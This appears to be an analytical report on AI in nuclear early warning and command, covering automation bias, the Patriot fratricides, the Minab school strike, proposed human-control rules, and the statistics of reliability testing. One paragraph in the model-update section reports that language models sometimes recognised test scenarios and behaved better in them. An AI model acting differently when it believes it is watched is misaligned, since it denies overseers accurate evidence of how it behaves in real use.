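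People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and how the adviser was described also affected the results.

The experiment doesn't show that a short training course on AI would make officers too trusting, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what participants already knew and did not assign some of them to a course. Most participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Officers who work with a system every day could be more sceptical, or could trust it more because it is usually right. The effect of the system's description is perhaps the most relevant finding for a warning centre, where every system will arrive with assurances of thorough testing.

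### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Trained crews made such errors during the 2003 invasion of Iraq while operating the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose radar and software identify approaching aircraft and missiles. At the time, the software followed rules and did not use machine learning, so the evidence concerns people's reliance on automation in general.

On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar tracked an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

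The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined these cases in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) and found three main weaknesses. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves worked badly, as earlier exercises had shown. Air-defence units lacked a common picture of the sky. The Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust its software.

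Automatic operation made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. But the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, and killed three people. The board pointed out that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen. Nuclear warning systems have the same base-rate problem.

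According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, the software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring unit and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat, with little on false alarms. They had the authority to hold fire, but they had learned to engage quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

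The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. More control would have helped this crew only if it had come with more time or better information. It can also be dangerous in a missile attack, because a crew that stops to check may be hit.

### The strike on the school in Minab

A more recent case involves AI directly, though its part in the error is unproven. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

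The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation. Four months after the strike, AP (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, and in October officials were planning to delay the report until after the November elections. Most of what is known about the inquiry therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

The error in the target data is the best-supported part of their account. The school had once belonged to a military compound, but a fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and public entrances. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building a military target when Central Command received them. Two people told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation appeared to show that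 the US military carried out the strike.

Bloomberg later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. A person had caught the error, but the correction never reached the people preparing the strike.

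Planners used AI through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps them choose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. In previous conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare target lists, and Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that officials told Bloomberg some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm, and no one from those teams had reviewed the site.

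Other accounts blame people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts can be reconciled with Bloomberg's. If staff wrongly assumed that the software was checking the age of the intelligence, that was both a human error and over-reliance on automation. The available reporting doesn't establish that AI selected the school or that Maven malfunctioned.

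Central Command's chief said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. If that was true of this target, a human was in the loop for the strike. More time might not have saved the school if reviewers had used it to reread the same database, but a recent satellite image or a link to the analyst's note could have saved it. Software could also have helped catch the error. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that look for inconsistencies in target intelligence, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

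Agahi treats Minab as a warning about nuclear decisions. The comparison is closest for nuclear target lists, which can also contain old records, although planners have months in peacetime to check them. Minab offers less evidence about attack warning, where officers have only minutes and cannot send anyone to look.

### The case for relying on people

People have caught false alarms before. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite warning in 1983, and American officers checked the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 against sensor data. Each time, people used knowledge that did not come from the faulty equipment, which is a good reason to keep them in the process.

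AI Frontiers adds that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, have little wish to hand such decisions to machines. In China, the authority to launch nuclear weapons belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. But leaders may also have an incentive to automate. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz ran survey experiments on British members of Parliament and the public, and found that a nuclear threat could be more credible if an automated system would carry it out. The study examined reactions to threats, so it does not show whether officials would catch a machine's mistake.

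New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* compares AI advice with today's situation, where a president may have only a few minutes to choose among nuclear options. Software that quickly estimated the military effects and civilian deaths of each option might improve that decision, even if it was still worse than one made after hours of discussion with experienced advisers. The comparison is fair, and it weakens any argument that assumes human judgement without AI is reliable.

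Officers caught past false alarms partly because the equipment was often easy to doubt. Petrov was working with a new system that he distrusted, and in June 1980 the American displays contradicted each other. A more accurate system would give officers fewer reasons for suspicion. If it raised one false alarm every ten years, many officers would finish their time in the warning centre without seeing one, and those who did see one would know that the system had an almost perfect record. Improving the software could therefore weaken the human check on it unless officers regularly practised with realistic false alarms.

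### Making human control operational

Proposals made in 2026 would turn the general promise into specific restrictions. In July, Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposed that algorithms assisting early warning have no physical connection to launch authority. He also proposed that AI not select targets for nuclear war plans or choose new ones after a nuclear war has begun, and that governments add automatic "firebreaks" that stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a person approves it.

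Physical separation would be a strong protection against unauthorised use, because a software error would have no link to travel along. But it would not stop the error from appearing on a president's screen. Kimball's proposal to move away from plans for prompt retaliation is more useful for that problem, because a leader who did not have to launch before enemy warheads arrived could wait for other evidence. Supporters of prompt launch would answer that waiting puts land-based missiles and command centres at risk, so this dispute is as much about nuclear strategy as about AI.

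*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), published in *Arms Control Today*, also calls for independent audits and regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations. Shanahan would require disclosure whenever generative AI, including language models, has contributed to assessments that support nuclear options. This rule would take little effort to implement and would not require a treaty. Reviewers would know which assessments to check, but the disclosure would not help them much unless it also specified which conclusions depend on AI.

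International audits would be much harder to arrange. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what software a warning centre runs, and states have good reason to hide the weaknesses an auditor would look for. A UN resolution of December 2025 asks for less than an audit, urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that command systems containing AI will remain under human control and will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

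Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that human control is insufficient as a goal. She questions what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI leaves so little time to decide that people need AI to keep up. A better display or a stricter rule about who gives the order would not solve either problem.

Williams proposes that each nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how its nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The reviews would have to cover AI in intelligence and other supporting systems as well as in the command system. She also warns that reviewers can no longer take for granted some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can adequately test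 them before use.

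## Can testing show that such a system is safe enough?

A claim that a warning system is safe enough needs a definition of the failure, a tolerable rate for it, and evidence that the system does not exceed that rate. The definition matters because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out. Engineers would count false alarms per year, since one can happen at any time, and misses as a share of attacks, since a system can miss an attack only when there is one.

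A government might ask that fewer than one false alarm a century reach the president and that the system miss no more than one attack in a hundred. Choosing those limits is a political decision, and engineers can only try to show whether a system meets them.

### How long would a test have to run?

Suppose serious false alarms arrive at a constant average rate of r a year, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. After a clean test, engineers can rule out any rate so high that a clean result would have been unlikely. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, "unlikely" means a chance below 5 per cent, and the limit is where

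e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r × T = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3 ÷ T.

If a system runs for T years without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/T per year. Showing that it produces fewer than one serious false alarm a century would take about 300 failure-free years (3 ÷ 0.01). Ten failure-free years would show only that the rate is below about 0.3 a year, or roughly one false alarm every three years. A single false alarm during the test would raise the requirement from 300 to about 474 years.

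Doctors use the same rule for rare complications. If none of n patients has suffered a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). By this rule, a system would have to detect about 300 attacks in a row to support the claim that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of attacks.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result with Bayes' rule. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees the program run for T years without failing should give it even odds of lasting another T years. After ten years without failure, the chance that it would last another century is 10 ÷ 110, or about 9 per cent. Greater confidence would require good reasons to trust the design before the test,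 which Littlewood and Strigini thought were hard to find for complex software.

Aircraft designers face an even more extreme version of the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

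Finding and fixing faults helps, but less and less as testing continues. In tests of a command-and-control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent errors appear first, so the remaining ones cause errors only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

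### Many copies and simulated years

If 300 copies of a warning system run for one year on the same satellite data, they will all produce the same outputs, so the test will cover only one year of events, not 300. Similarly, replaying ten years of recordings thirty times covers only ten years of events.

Simulation can provide new events quickly. The hypothetical system used earlier judges 10,000 sensor events a year, so 300 years amount to three million events. A computer could work through them in three and a half days at a tenth of a second each.

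Making those events realistic is difficult but necessary, because the 3/T rule applies only to conditions like those in the test. A simulator without sunlit clouds could not reproduce the Soviet false alarm of 1983, however long it ran. Engineers also cannot calculate a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. If war made false alarms 50 times as frequent, a system that just met the one-a-century target in peacetime would average one every two years in wartime.

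Some 20 years after first making their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. They added that doubts now centred on the test harness, which feeds the program its inputs, and the oracle, which decides whether each answer is right. For simulated missile launches, the oracle is simple because the simulator records whether there was a missile. But an oracle for judging whether an adversary is preparing to strike would have to contain somebody's theory of that adversary, as would synthetic training data.

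Testing can still produce useful measurements despite these limits. Ashmore, writing from a British defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. For example, to support a claim that a track classifier misses fewer than one missile in 1,000, they would need to test it on about 3,000 representative missile tracks without a miss, which is a large but conceivable number of launches.

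Designers can also rely less on the software. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited guidelines for British nuclear power that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to have separate safeguards. The American rule that a second kind of sensor must confirm an alert follows the same principle.

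### A safety target borrowed from nuclear power

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a War on the Rocks article, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose regulating AI in nuclear command the way the United States regulates nuclear power plants. "Performance-based" regulation sets a result and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates this with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device. "Risk-informed" regulation uses estimates of how likely different accidents are, instead of only requiring a backup for each foreseen fault.

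American researchers began to quantify reactor accidents this way in a 1975 study, and the commission expanded the work after the Three Mile Island accident. By 1986, it had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

Saltini and Pan suggest that the United States and China first agree that AI in nuclear command must not increase the risk of nuclear use. The two countries could then set a measurable target, such as a chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Unlike a promise to keep a human in the loop, the target would still apply if the human failed to notice an error. It would also apply equally to old and new technology.

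Nobody could confirm such a target by observing the system, because that would take 30 million years without a failure. Engineers would instead estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Saltini and Pan describe an event tree, which starts with one failure and follows its possible consequences. In their example, an AI system hallucinates threat data. A backup system may correct the data, or an operator may check the source. If both safeguards fail, the false data lead to a recommendation to strike. They classify a resulting launch as accidental, although in CNA's terms it would be leadership decision escalation.

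### A small fault tree

A fault tree works backwards from an accident. Suppose the accident is a nuclear launch when nobody has attacked, and it can happen in one of two ways: a leader orders a launch because of a false warning, or software sends an order that no leader gave. Each requires several failures to occur together. All the values in this table are invented.

| What has to go wrong | Invented value | Could anyone estimate it? |
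|---|---|---|
| **Mistaken order** | | |
| AI raises a false attack warning | 0.1 a year | In peacetime, within the 3/T limit |
| A second sensor wrongly confirms it | 1 in 100 | Roughly, from past false alarms |
| Officers present it to the president as real | 1 in 20 | Only from exercises |
| The president orders a launch | 1 in 50 | No |
| **Order without a leader** | | |
| Software sends a launch order by mistake | 1 in 1,000 a year | Partly, from tests |
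| The equipment accepts the order as valid | 1 in 10,000 | Yes, from repeated trials |
| The crew fails to stop it | 1 in 10 | Only from exercises |

Multiplying the values in each group gives the chance that all its failures happen together:

- Mistaken order: 0.1 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1 in 1 million a year.
- Order without a leader: 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 100 million a year.

Together, the two risks come to slightly more than 1 in 1 million a year, about ten times the limit Saltini and Pan suggest. Almost all of the total comes from a president acting on a false warning, so a better lock on the launch equipment would hardly change it.

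The least certain number is the chance that the president orders a launch. No president has ever faced a warning that every adviser believed, and a president in an exercise knows that it is an exercise, so the figure of 1 in 50 is a guess. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 1 in 17 million and the same equipment would meet the target. If it were 1 in 2, the total would be about 1 in 40,000 and the equipment would miss the target.

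The second sensor's value is uncertain too, because correlated errors could make it a much weaker safeguard. Each value also depends on circumstances. For example, officers and the president would both be more likely to believe a warning in a crisis.

A fault tree is more trustworthy for comparing two designs, since the unknown values may cancel out. If better software cuts false warnings from 0.1 to 0.02 a year and the other values stay the same, the risk of a mistaken order falls by a factor of five, however likely the president is to act on a false warning. But if officers came to trust the better software and passed on one false warning in four instead of one in twenty, the whole benefit would disappear.

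The tree also leaves out anything the analysts who drew it did not think of. Littlewood and Strigini list missing branches among the ways such models fail. In 1979, simulated data entered the live display of the American warning system. An analyst drawing a tree of that system a year earlier could easily have omitted a branch for this.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational factors poorly, and that countries may find they cannot confidently quantify the risk. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is a good reason for a government to draw the tree privately, but a weaker basis for a treaty, because Washington could not check the numbers Beijing used in its own tree, and each side could meet the target by choosing optimistic numbers.

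### Do AI evaluations meet established safety standards?

Developers usually test AI models with benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and red-teaming (people trying to provoke harmful answers). Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that these tests fall well short of what engineers have long required of safety-critical systems. An aviation authority approves a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. Similarly, they say, a good score on general tasks does not show that a model is fit for military command.

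Khlaaf and Myers West also object to the way AI companies use the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. Some AI companies claim in theirs that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the phrase or saying what probability of one would be tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West want public institutions to set that probability, because otherwise the companies selling the systems decide how much risk everybody else must accept.

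One widely used scale from established standards has four safety integrity levels. The highest allows a system to fail in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the cases where people need it. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets even the looser of those limits would take about 30,000 successes in a row. A perfect score on 500 benchmark questions would support a failure rate below 0.6 per cent, which corresponds to the second-lowest level, but only if the questions closely resembled the real task.

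Their supporting claim that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data is too strong, as the 2026 results on unfamiliar games contradict it. Their main argument still holds, because even if a model can solve new problems, anyone relying on it needs evidence of how often it fails at a particular job.

A defender of military AI could reply that existing warning systems never met such a standard either. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that developers did not usually supply rigorous proof for the most critical software. Civil aviation guidance set no numerical limits for software errors because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a major industrial standard, recommends statistical testing while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest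 reliability.

The operating record of nuclear warning systems is not proof of safety either. The United States has had missile-warning radars since 1960 and has never launched because of a false alarm. Even if the equipment had stayed the same for all 66 years, the 3/T rule would support only the claim that mistaken launches happen less than once every 22 years on average.

Engineers have not proved the older software safe either, but that does not show that AI is safe enough. Officers have had decades to learn the older software's faults, and engineers can read its rules. A sensible test would compare the old and new systems on the same data, including data that caused the old one to give false alarms.

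### What happens when the model changes?

A long test provides evidence only about the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can't assume a program is even as reliable after a repair as it was before, because the repair may have introduced a worse fault. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to rule-based software affects only one function. But retraining a neural network may change numbers that the model uses for many kinds of input, so an update that improves its recognition of one missile could make it worse at recognising another.

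Developers release new versions of the leading language models every few months, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new models within 30 days of their release. Thirty days without a serious error would support only the claim that the error rate is below about three a month. If a new version replaced the old one every six months, even an error-free record would support only a claim that the rate is below about six a year.

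Earlier successes provide limited reassurance. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten good updates, the next would still have a 1-in-12 chance of falling short. The military could avoid this problem by keeping one version for years, but it would also keep that version's errors. Even then, the model would need new tests when its sensors, instructions or connections changed.

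A test can also mislead if a model behaves differently in use. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported that leading language models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario was a test, and that some behaved better when they did. Testers therefore cannot be sure that a model that behaves well in a test will also do so in ordinary use. The war games are a simpler example, because GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games did not predict its behaviour under a deadline.

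One safeguard is to run a new system alongside the old one for a long period, with real data but no influence on any decision. This would expose differences between tests and daily use. It would not show how the system behaves in a nuclear crisis unless one occurred during that period.

### How the Pentagon tests AI

The Pentagon has asked for some of the right testing tools. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a March request from the Defense Innovation Unit for a common system that could test any developer's model as soon as it appears. The system should compare how people perform alone, how AI performs alone and how the two perform together, which would help measure over-reliance. It should also simulate network failures and attacks on the model.

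However, the organisations that would have to judge the results have been shrinking. War on the Rocks reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational test office in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* says that some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. GAO warned that weapons could now reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not confirm any such case.

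In December 2025, GAO found that the department's test policies covering most of its weapons spending largely omitted leading practices such as repeated testing during development and digital twins (detailed computer models of a system).

Another GAO review, published on 14 October 2026, examined 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use, which could be a sign of careful testing. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. This is more worrying, because monitoring is the main way to discover that a test was unrealistic. The division that manages education on the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised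 posts by February. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April.

These accounts suggest that the Pentagon is short of people who could test the intelligence and planning software that nuclear commanders also use. None of them describes the testing of nuclear warning systems, which is largely secret and may be stricter.

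### Which faults would each method find?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes fail-safe reviews of the whole nuclear enterprise, whereas most tests examine one product. Williams points out that the builders of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review could bring the two groups together to trace where AI-generated information goes and ask what would happen if it were wrong. It could find a forgotten link between a planning tool and a warning display, for example, but it would not measure how often either fails.

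The table shows what each method could reveal about the four technical sources of risk. The ratings are rough.

| Method | Performance | Training data | Task fit | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in operation | Frequent errors | Gaps that show up in peacetime | Only if outcomes become known | Those that happen during the test |
| Simulation | Rare errors, if realistic | Gaps the designers imagined | Little | Yes, if it includes the whole chain |
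| Fault tree | No, needs error rates as inputs | No | Little | Known connections |
| Engineering safety case | Yes, if the evidence is good | Partly | Yes, because it must specify the use | Partly |
| Retesting after updates | New errors on old tests | Little | No | Only if the whole chain runs again |
| Fail-safe review | Little | Missing conditions that experts notice | Yes | Yes, including forgotten links |

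Poor task fit is the hardest of the four sources of risk to find by testing, because some tasks, such as advising on nuclear use, have no agreed right answer to test against. Reviewers can expose that problem before testing, through a safety case or a fail-safe review, by asking what evidence would show that the advice was wrong. If nobody can answer, they can recommend not using AI for the task.
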